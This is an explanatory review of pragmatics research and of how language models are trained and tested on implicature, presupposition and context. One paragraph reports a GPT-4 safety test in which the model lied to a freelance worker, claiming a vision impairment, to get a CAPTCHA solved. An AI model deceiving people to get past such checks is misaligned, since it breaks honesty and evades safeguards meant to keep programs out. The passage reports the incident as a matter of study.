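# Where and why language models fall short of people in pragmatics and context-dependent communication

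## What pragmatic understanding is and how language models are trained

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves". Most listeners take the reply to mean "no", although the speaker has said nothing about fingerprints. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now encounter such replies in many conversations. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) points out that people increasingly operate software by talking to it, and they speak to it indirectly, as they do to other people. Researchers have used theory, tests and live experiments to study whether the models work out what such speakers mean.

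Much of that research starts from the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, who separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, that is, conveys without saying it. What a speaker says stays close to the conventional meaning of the words. Even this much takes some context, since the listener has to know who "I" is and which occasion the speaker has in mind. The rest is inference, and Grice's general pattern for it, applied to the gloves, runs as follows:

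1. The speaker has said that they wore gloves on the occasion in question.
2. The listener asked about fingerprints and has no reason to think that the speaker is refusing to answer.
3. A remark about gloves would be beside the point unless the speaker thought that it settled the question. Gloves cover the fingertips, and covered fingertips leave no prints, so the speaker must think that there are none.
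4. The speaker can expect the listener to know this about gloves and to follow the reasoning.
5. The speaker has done nothing to block the conclusion, and so either intends the listener to draw it or is willing to let that happen.

The speaker has therefore implicated "no". To infer this, the listener needs both a fact about gloves and an expectation about how people talk. In Grice's account, listeners may grasp the meaning at once, without going through each step, as long as an argument of this kind could replace the intuition.

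### Maxims and implicature

The expectation in the second and third steps is an instance of Grice's cooperative principle, under which speakers fit what they say to the accepted purpose of the conversation at that stage. Grice sorted the more specific maxims into four categories and compared each category to a case from practical work, to show that talk is one kind of cooperative activity among others.

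| Category | Maxims | Grice's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | Someone mending a car needs four screws; the helper hands over four |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for | A cook needs sugar; the helper does not pass the salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | A cook is mixing ingredients; the helper does not offer a good book |
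| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The helper makes it plain what they are doing and gets on with it |

Speakers often break these maxims, and listeners draw conclusions from the breach. In one of Grice's cases, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and the letter mentions only excellent English and regular attendance. The tutor knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more than this. The most likely explanation is that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down. In another case, a traveller planning a route asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be useful, but a more exact one would have broken the maxim against speaking without evidence, so the traveller concludes that the other person does not know which town the friend lives in.

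All of these are conversational implicatures that depend on the particular occasion. Ruis and colleagues give another example, in which Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday, he replies "I have to work," and she understands that he is declining. If she had asked why he was up so early, the same words would not have implied a refusal. Grice called such implicatures particularized. He contrasted them with generalized implicatures, which a phrase normally carries unless something in the situation prevents it.

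Experimenters have found scalar implicature the easiest kind of implicature to test. In a scalar implicature, the listener infers from a speaker's use of a weaker word that a stronger one would be false. The psychologists Huang and Snedeker (2011) give the example of a mother who asks whether her child has finished the ice cream sandwiches. The child answers, "I ate some of them." On the literal reading, which is what the words alone say, this is true even if the child ate every one. On the pragmatic reading, which is what a listener takes the speaker to mean, some are left. The mother reaches the pragmatic reading by applying the maxim of Quantity. "All" would have been just as short and more informative, and the child is in a position to know whether it was true, so she infers that it was false.

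A speaker can cancel an implicature, that is, withdraw it without self-contradiction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, until the speaker adds "Indeed, all do." The person in the first exchange could likewise have said "I wore gloves, but one of them tore." Context can also cancel an implicature without added words, as when everyone present can tell that the speaker is understating. An implicature can thus be false even when what the speaker says is true. Grice added that an implicature may be indeterminate, because several explanations of a remark may each preserve the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Anyone who writes an answer key for a test of implicature therefore cannot justify it from the words alone and has to rely on how people actually understand the remark.

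### Presupposition, indirect requests and common ground

A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field's test sets by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example "The Queen of England is bald", which takes for granted that England has exactly one queen. Denying the sentence leaves the presupposition in place, since someone who replies "No, she isn't" still accepts that there is such a queen. A single word can introduce a presupposition, as "again" does in "She was late again". Questions have presuppositions too, and a listener who simply answers leaves them unchallenged. Ruis and colleagues cite "which linguist invented the lightbulb", where giving any name would be a mistake and the apt response is that no linguist did.

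In an indirect speech act, a person does one thing with words by doing another. "Could you close the door?" is literally a question about ability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* observes that the hearer usually closes the door instead of saying "Yes." A request makes sense only if the hearer can comply, so asking about that ability points towards the request. Philosophers disagree over whether the speaker has performed two acts, a question and a request, or has asked a question that merely functions as a request. On either account, a hearer who only says "Yes" has misunderstood the speaker.

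These inferences rely on information that both parties can use. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men now know about the visit, but it is not common ground because neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both of them, it would have been common ground, and Fred could have asked Barney "Where shall we take her?" without explanation.

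The difference is awkward to define formally. On one definition, a fact is common ground between two people if each has the information, each has the information that they both have it, and so on without end. Clark counts 30 propositions for two people after only four rounds, and 120 for three people, and it is implausible that anyone holds that many in mind. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative built on a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement to meet at noon. Each person has the information that the agreement exists, and the agreement indicates to each that they will meet at noon and that the other has the same information about the agreement.

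Common ground can be personal, built from experiences that particular people have shared, or communal, such as the professional knowledge two strangers can rely on once they discover that both are pediatricians. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker linked common ground to presupposition by treating a speaker's presuppositions as roughly what the speaker already takes to be common ground.

People also have to maintain common ground, because speakers hesitate and listeners mishear. Clark calls this work grounding. In a conversation he quotes, Roger haltingly asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the phrase ("Have a car?") and he confirms it before she answers that they do not. People make sure only that they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, and then go on.

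### How developers make a language model

Developers of language models do not begin by teaching any of this explicitly. The usual sequence, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it, begins with pretraining on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model is a network with anywhere from millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, its parameters. At each position in the text it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. In symbols, the procedure maximizes

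L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model has to go on, and Θ stands for the parameters. To predict the last word of "He wore gloves, so he left no fingerprints", it helps to have picked up something about gloves, and in this way a good deal of knowledge about the world enters the parameters without anyone labelling it. How far such a procedure could also supply a grasp of speakers' intentions is a matter on which theories of meaning differ.

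Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Ruis and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In benchmark-level tuning, annotators write one instruction for an entire dataset, so thousands of examples share the same wording. In example-level tuning, each example has its own instruction, which makes the training data more varied.

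Developers next train the model on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers from the model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Some developers replace some of the human judgments with those of a stronger language model. The aims of this stage include getting the model to follow instructions better, fabricate fewer facts and produce less offensive output.

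Developers also train many recent models to reason before they answer. They may fine-tune a model on worked chains of reasoning, and they may use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and an automatic checker marks the result right or wrong. This works best where the result can be checked automatically, such as a mathematical answer or whether code compiles. For a checker to mark answers about implicature, people would first have to say what each remark conveyed. Once the model is in use, a thinking mode lets it write out reasoning before the answer, which takes more computing time and may give a better result.

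Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the sequence of training stages varies from model to model and that companies seldom publish all of it. A difference in behaviour between two commercial models is therefore hard to trace to any one stage.

A spurious proxy, or shortcut, is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. If most people who mention work in the training data are turning down an invitation, a model may learn to treat the word "work" as a refusal and then misread an acceptance such as "I have to work until six, so I'll come straight from the office."

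### Three meanings of "human-level"

Researchers who call a model "human-level" most often mean that its average accuracy matches people's on the same items. Ruis and colleagues, who had five people answer each item in their test, use the phrase this way. But the averages can be equal even if the model and people get different items wrong. A model could match the human average while failing on remarks that no person would misunderstand, if it does better on items where people are careless.

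A more demanding comparison checks whether a model's answers vary in the same way as people's. Suppose that 60 people in 100 take "some" to mean "not all" in a certain sentence and 40 take it literally. A model that chooses "not all" on every run matches the majority but not the 60–40 split, and when a sentence has no agreed right answer, that split may be the only thing worth matching. *Implicature in Interaction* distinguishes performance on benchmarks (standard test sets) from alignment with human interpretations.

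"Human-level" can also refer to success in a shared task. In a reference game, which Ma and colleagues list among the common designs, one partner describes an item from a set of pictures or objects and the other has to pick it out. Success depends on how the partners work together, including the questions they ask when a description is unclear, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. But a pair can reach the right picture even when the model's descriptions are poor, if a patient human partner keeps asking for clarification. Experimenters therefore also have to look at how many words and turns the pair needed and which partner cleared up misunderstandings.

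## What theories of meaning predict about language models

Pretraining shows a model what people wrote, but rarely what they wanted to achieve by writing it. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can make up for this. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Communicative intent is what the speaker wants to bring about, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can convey, and understanding as recovering i from e.

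A listener starts from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same each time they are used, and uses it to work out what the speaker intends. Training text contains only the words, so in Bender and Koller's view a model has no evidence from which to learn either the intents or the conventional meanings.

### The octopus

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

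The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A may be satisfied. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus can't help her because it can't connect "bear" or "sticks" with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but the prediction behind the example was more cautious. People keep forming new intents as circumstances change, and no stock of memorized replies can cover them all, so the octopus must eventually give a reply that exposes it. Bender and Koller expected that such a system might still score well on tests that tolerate some errors. Their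 argument therefore implies good average scores with failures in unfamiliar situations. It is hard to refute, though, because it doesn't specify when the octopus must fail. They also wrote that their argument would seem to be contradicted if models trained on unpaired text in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on translations, but that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

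The argument also applies in full only to a base model trained on text. In another of their examples, a model reads all the Java code on a public site and then has to run a program. They argue that code alone does not show what programs do, but they concede that unit tests, which pair an input with its expected output, would supply part of what is missing to a learner equipped to recognize them. They make similar concessions for text paired with photographs and for dialogues with a record of whether the exchange succeeded. A chatbot that has been through preference training has had evidence of which answers people wanted, so the argument does not fully apply to it.

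Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model acting as an agent can delete a file, fail to open it afterwards, and so get feedback from the world on the word "delete". Most of this feedback reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting as an agent changes how a model represents meaning.

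Several replies to the octopus concern reference, or how words come to stand for things. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one in which a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "prime number" does, and text records such relations. Another reply is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. Patel and Pavlick found some experimental support by giving GPT-3 a few direction words in a grid world written out as text. The model extended the pattern to new direction words, even when the experimenters rotated the world, but failed when they scrambled the mapping. This work bears on what "gloves" refers to, but less on the fingerprints exchange, where a listener can know exactly what gloves are and still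 miss the implied "no".

### Traces of the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) addresses intent directly. In its simplified picture, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms a communicative intention consistent with them, and produces an utterance to carry it out. The training data contain only the utterances. But each document mostly comes from one writer in one state of mind, so guessing that state helps predict the next word. To continue a text that claims rutabagas are sentient, for example, a model has to estimate what else a person who believed this would believe.

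Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten propositions that its author believed but did not identify the author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text, then applied a simple classifier to the network's internal state partway through new articles. The classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, the network wrote like an author of that type 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the type of author without being given labels, and this representation affected what it wrote.

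Andreas reviews a study by Radford and colleagues that found something similar in real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

Both cases are easy tests of the hypothesis. The encyclopedia's writers have only three possible states of mind, which are visible in the propositions they write, and a reviewer's attitude takes one of two values. Andreas says such findings cover only narrow slices of belief and intention, and warns that a model learning hidden variables without labels often learns the wrong ones.

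The natural prediction is that language models will understand some implicatures better than others. After a character or chat participant says "I wore gloves", the text often goes on to show how the listener understood the remark, and a model can learn from that. It has much less to learn from when writers leave the listener's interpretation unstated, or when the speaker's intention depended on a glance.

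The account also predicts that a model will do better when the prompt reveals more about the speaker's aims. Andreas cites a test by Lin and colleagues, who chose questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", it answered 58% truthfully. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that text attributed to professors has different statistics. Results like this cannot settle whether that is a different explanation or the same one reworded.

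Recognizing an intention is different from having one, and most tests of pragmatics require only recognition, the more modest ability. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a reply to the octopus argument, grants that a language model produces output only when prompted and that the human operator typically supplies the intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a partial exception. During safety tests of GPT-4, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In reasoning that the testers had prompted it to produce, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had set the overall goal, but the plan to deceive arose during the task.

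### Formal and functional competence

A model could learn some of the skills behind language from text and learn others poorly. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide these skills into formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, including how words agree with each other and which word can fill which slot. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

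They base the division on evidence from the human brain. In brain scans, a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about other people's mental states. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still play chess and handle complicated social situations.

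On this view, next-word prediction should teach formal competence well, while functional competence should improve less steadily and often need training aimed at it. The prediction about formal competence has good support. One model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. Models can also handle the form of a construction but have trouble reasoning from its meaning. For example, they are sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but can have trouble inferring that the semantics is better after reading that the syntax is.

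Pragmatics doesn't belong wholly to either formal or functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues think it draws on the brain's language network and on other areas, including a network that people use to infer mental states, which responds more strongly to sarcasm, indirect speech and implicature. They leave open whether the language network supports the parts of pragmatics that are easiest for models. They also don't rule out models acquiring functional competence, because so much of what people know and do is written down. This is their main difference from Bender and Koller, although van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, see the two papers' distinctions as similar.

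*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) criticizes the distinction between formal and functional skills, objecting that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not show that language and thought develop separately in a child. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested the distinction more directly in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by looking inside five models at how they perform ten tasks, half formal and half functional. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task with everything else disabled. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as the brain evidence would suggest, but they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single "language network". However, when the researchers used one task's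 circuit to perform another task, formal circuits did better on formal tasks and functional circuits on functional ones. This is weak support for a division inside the models. The distinction in skills does not depend on such a division, because a system could have uneven abilities without neatly separated parts.

### Conversation as joint work

Bender and Koller describe listeners as active participants in communication, and illustrate this with two examples from Clark's earlier work. In one, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to think of a pose with one hand inside the coat. In the other, "two China trips" at a party refers to two guests who have each recently been to China.

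Clark treats this work as shared by the partners. He and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs proposed a principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people try to minimize their combined effort. A speaker who cannot think of a name may say "the tall one, with the, um, hat" and let the listener confirm or ask. A few seconds of repair take less effort from the pair than a perfect description would take from the speaker. Once a phrase has worked, the pair can rely on it, and in reference games pairs soon shorten their descriptions.

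By this standard, the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" is poor conversation even if A is pleased with it, since A has to supply nearly all its meaning. Next-word prediction does not penalize a model for making its partner work harder. So we would expect a model that has only learned to continue text to be weak at asking questions that would spare its user rounds of correction, and slow to shorten its descriptions when a short one would do. Preference training might not fix this, because raters who judge one answer at a time may favour a full reply over a question that would help only later.

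### Does "not all" cost effort?

Theories of scalar implicature disagree about how a listener gets from "some" to "not all". In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of working it out, and stop when they find one. If the mother in Huang and Snedeker's example wants to know whether any ice cream sandwiches are left, "I ate some of them" is useful only if it means "not all", so she will infer that. If she wants to know whether the child has eaten any dairy, the literal reading answers her question and she has no reason to go further. The pragmatic reading should therefore take extra processing and appear mainly where the context calls for it.

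Stephen Levinson argued that listeners infer "not all" from "some" by default, unless something in the context cancels the inference. Inference is faster than speech, so listeners save time by relying on general rules of thumb, one of which is that what a speaker has not said is not the case. On this account, listeners should reach the pragmatic reading quickly and need extra work to reach the literal one.

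Each account suggests a different kind of error in a language model. If the inference is a default, a model could learn it from frequency alone, provided that "some" usually occurs in texts where "all" would be false. The model would then probably err by failing to cancel the inference, as in the dairy case. If the inference takes effort, a model might draw it only when it has room to reason before answering. Response times are a poor measure of this effort, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. The text that a model writes in thinking mode is a better measure, and experimenters have used reasoning models to test the two accounts.

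### Calculating the inference

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning about "some" into a calculation. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only which sentences are true in which states of the world. A speaker then chooses words that would help this listener, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. If words cost nothing to say, the three steps are

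L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

S(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^α

L₁(s | u) ∝ S(u | s) · P(s)

where s is a state, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false, and the sign ∝ means that the values have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α is the speaker's rationality, that is, how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative words.

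Suppose the child ate either all of the sandwiches or some but not all, that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that the child can say only "some" or "all".

1. The literal listener hears "some". It is true in both states, so "not all" gets probability 1/2. "All" is true in only one state, which gets probability 1.
2. If the child did not eat them all, "all" would be false, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1.
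3. If the child did eat them all, both words are true. With α = 1 their weights are 1/2 for "some" and 1 for "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3. With α = 4 the weight of "some" falls to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and its probability to 1/17.
4. The pragmatic listener compares the two ways in which "some" could have come about. With α = 1, "not all" has probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. With α = 4, it has probability 1 / (1 + 1/17) = 17/18.

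| After hearing "some" | Probability of "not all" |
|---|---|
| Literal listener | 1/2 |
| Pragmatic listener, α = 1 | 3/4 |
| Pragmatic listener, α = 4 | 17/18 |

In this calculation, the implicature is a matter of degree and depends on context. If the mother had been 90% sure beforehand that the child had eaten everything, the same calculation with α = 1 would give "not all" a probability of only 19%. The calculation doesn't favour Levinson over Sperber and Wilson, because it gives the listener's conclusion but not how long the listener takes to reach it.

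The result also depends heavily on which alternatives the modeller includes. If the child could just as easily have said "some but not all", then "some" would be equally likely in both states, and the pragmatic listener would again give each state a probability of 1/2, whatever the value of α. Modellers can restore the implicature by penalising the longer phrase, but they still have to decide which alternatives to include. They usually list these by hand, which limits the models to small, prepared examples.

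Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, let a language model supply the alternatives. Their three case studies use procedures other than the Rational Speech Act model, but each also needs a list of alternatives. In the first, a reference game, a language model proposes descriptions of the target item and judges which items each description fits. A fixed rule then counts how many of the other items each description excludes. If no description excludes them all, the language model adds detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds.

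Across the studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were reliable at proposing alternatives but less reliable at making judgments, where they did better on intuitive questions than on measures taken from linguistic theory. Language models thus seem to have learned a good deal about what a speaker might have said instead, which Grice's reasoning depends on. The weaker judgments are harder to interpret, because the prompts were simple and most people would also struggle to apply a linguist's technical measures.

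### Is human pragmatics the wrong yardstick?

All these theories describe people. In *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, Gvoždiak (2026) argues that research on language models relies too heavily on such theories, and proposes probabilistic pragmatics, particularly the Rational Speech Act model, as a better match for how neural networks work. Gvoždiak also criticizes "substitutionalism", a set of habits that includes treating one model as AI in general, treating one language as all language, and replacing human participants with models while ignoring how people's own communication changes. Another complaint is "context frustration", which arises because the amount of text a model can process keeps growing while the context it shares with its user collapses.

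The proposed remedy, the Rational Speech Act model, still relies on a human standard. Like Grice, it describes a speaker who wants to be informative and a listener who expects this. Researchers often obtain its prior probabilities by asking people, and they judge it by how well it fits people's answers. Its pragmatic listener assigns probabilities to states of the world, whereas a language model assigns them to the next token. Even context frustration presupposes a human standard, since it counts the loss of shared context as a failure of communication.

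It also makes practical sense to keep the human standard for interpretation. If a user answers an invitation with "I have to work" and an assistant adds the party to the calendar, the assistant has misunderstood the user, regardless of which theory best describes its network.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how a model reaches an answer, or how researchers test it. A model need not follow the same steps as people, and van Duijn and colleagues warn against dismissing an ability because a model achieves it in an unfamiliar way. They point out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. A base model may also fail to answer in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

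Gvoždiak's point about changing human behaviour also affects the choice of human baseline. Most baselines record how people interpret remarks made to other people. If users come to speak more literally to a chatbot than to a friend, "I ate some of them" may suggest "not all" less strongly when typed to the chatbot, and the right baseline would be what those users meant.

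## Tests that ask models what a speaker meant

Much of the evidence on how language models interpret what people say comes from multiple-choice tests. For each question, the experimenter describes a short scene, quotes a character in it and lists several interpretations of the quote. The model chooses one, a group of people answer the same questions, and the experimenter compares the scores.

In one item from *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a timid house guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The possible interpretations include a literal question about whether the host is cold, a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater and a suggestion that the host put on a jacket. The request fits best because the draft comes from the window and a timid guest may not like to give a host instructions. The same question could convey any of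 the other meanings in a different scene, so a model can't rely only on what people usually mean by these words.

Experimenters can record a model's choice in two ways, and Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, tried both. In multiple-choice prompting, the model sees lettered options and replies with a letter. In cloze prompting, the model sees only the scene and the question, and the experimenters calculate how probable it finds each answer as a continuation. A long answer would lose simply because it contains more tokens, so they average over its length:

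score(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | scene, question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where a is an answer and n is the number of tokens in it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This works even for a base model that would not reliably reply with a letter.

Model scores need to be compared with both chance and human scores. Guessing gives 50% on a test with two options and 20% on a test with five. People score below 100% because they do not all understand a remark in the same way.

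### The early test sets

Ruis and colleagues used the simplest version, in which the model decides whether an indirect answer such as "I wore gloves" means yes or no. People averaged 86.2%. Base models and models tuned on conversations or with one instruction per dataset scored well below that. Models tuned with a separate instruction for each example did much better, and their accuracy rose most reliably with size. The best base model would have needed at least five times as many parameters to match them. Ruis and colleagues suggest that these models do better because their training is more varied, with each example in effect a new task.

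GPT-4, which was in the better group, scored 82.3% with one example in the prompt and 86.5% with five worked examples. So by 2023, a yes-or-no test on one-line replies could no longer distinguish the best model from the average person.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues were already testing a wider range of remarks. Their 2023 paper, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, compared people and models on seven phenomena. Sravanthi and colleagues cite that study and the one by Ruis and colleagues as evidence that models struggle with humour, irony and conversational maxims. An ironic speaker openly says something they do not believe, so the listener has to notice this before looking for the intended meaning.

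PUB has 14 tasks and 28,000 items, about 6,100 of them new. They cover implicature, presupposition, reference and deixis (the use of words such as "here" and "now", whose meaning depends on who is speaking, where and when). Sravanthi and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, and three people answered 100 items from each task. Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of T5, came close to people on many tasks while T5 did not, which suggests that instruction tuning can help a lot.

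The most informative results come from pairs of tasks that share the same material. In one pair, two people discuss something and one of them uses a figure of speech. In one task, the model has to decide whether the second speaker agrees with the first. In the other, the second speaker agrees and then adds a figurative remark, and the model has to decide whether the agreement is sincere or sarcastic. People did about equally well on both, but models with more than 13 billion parameters averaged 13 points lower on the sarcasm task than on the agreement task. When one speaker called a book a quick, entertaining read and the other agreed and said that reading it was "a fun little jog", Llama 2 classified the reply as sarcastic disagreement.

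Sravanthi and colleagues also added hints to questions about figurative sentences. The models' accuracy was about 20 points lower when the hint explained why the wrong reading was wrong than when it explained why the right one was right. For people, the difference was one point. In one item, a former slave "tasted freedom shortly before she died". The hint contrasted tasting something with dying before getting it, and Llama 2 then chose the answer in which she died before she was free. The models seem to have chosen whichever option shared words with the hint instead of using the hint's meaning. A lack of world knowledge is a less likely explanation for the low scores in general, because the models did no better on deixis, which requires hardly any.

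Errors in the answer key may explain some of the remaining gap. Sravanthi and colleagues measured agreement with the phi coefficient, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for a chance relationship. On the sarcasm task, people's answers agreed with the key at 0.94 and with Llama 2's answers at 0.34, so the model was clearly at fault. But on a task about presuppositions in dialogue, people agreed with the key at only 0.35. In one item from that task, a hotel guest complains of being "knee-deep in cockroaches", and the key treats "The room is unhygienic" as a valid assumption. Llama 2 rejected it and was marked wrong. By the usual test, a presupposition survives denial, but a receptionist who replied "No, you aren't" would not be accepting that the room was unhygienic, so the assumption is only an inference from the complaint. The gap of about 15 points that Sravanthi and colleagues report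 for presupposition is hard to interpret if many items are like this one.

PUB still influences how specialists describe the field. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues write that scores on functional and pragmatic understanding are overall "well below human performance", and cite only PUB for this. The models PUB tested were already old when the textbook came out, so PUB is weak support for a statement about current models.

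Another study from the same period found that models outperformed people. Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Does GPT-4 Surpass Human Performance in Linguistic Pragmatics?*, gave five models and 147 people dialogue tasks based on Grice's principles. GPT-4 scored 4.80 and the best person 4.55, according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025). The human averages were far lower, at 2.80 for a group of mostly Serbian students and 2.34 for native English speakers in the United States. Even GPT-3 scored above both averages, at 3.25.

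These averages are suspiciously low. Adults who understood less than half of what GPT-4 understood would have trouble getting through an ordinary conversation. The scores may partly reflect how hard participants tried or how familiar they were with such exercises, which could also explain why the students did better than the Americans. The study shows GPT-4 was good at the tasks, but the choice of human baseline probably accounts for much of its lead.

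### The same question in different scenes

To isolate the effect of context, Arai and Ren kept the wording of each question fixed and changed only the scene. Without a scene, "Have you done your homework?" is a plain enquiry. When a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game, he means that she should stop playing and do her homework. A panicked student who asks her classmates conveys that she hasn't finished hers. A teaching assistant who asks it after noticing that they posted the wrong assignment is expressing regret.

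They built the test in five steps:

1. They wrote 30 everyday questions and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to expand the list to 300.
2. For each question they selected purposes far from its usual one, using a list of 23 that included scolding, warning, offering and apologizing.
3. GPT-4o wrote scenes in which a speaker could use the question for that purpose, and a comment that spelled out the implied meaning. It could decline if no such scene was plausible.
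4. Each item offered five comments: the one GPT-4o had written for that scene, the question's default meaning, and three that it had written for other purposes.
5. The researchers recruited 62 people online to answer the items, and kept an item only if at least four of its five annotators chose the same comment. That comment became the right answer, even where GPT-4o had meant something else.

This left 819 items, from which Arai and Ren picked 400 hard ones. They tested each of 12 models on these items three times, with three solved examples in the prompt.

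| | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 88% |
| o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-5 mini | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 45% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which contradicts Arai and Ren's introduction, where they give GPT-4o 76% and call it the best model. Differences of one or two points between models are within statistical noise. Asking for a written explanation before the answer made little difference. With this change, o3 stayed at 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 62% and GPT-5 mini rose to 62%.

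Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors, one of which is finding hostility where people find none. In one scene, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries and an older one confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." It seems to have treated confidence as condescension, whereas people assumed that siblings help each other unless something suggests otherwise.

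The other error is to read too much into a single detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music now asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. People took this as a request to turn the volume down, but the model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The apology fits the scene, but it assumes that the parent looks sheepish out of regret, when the parent may just find it awkward to ask again.

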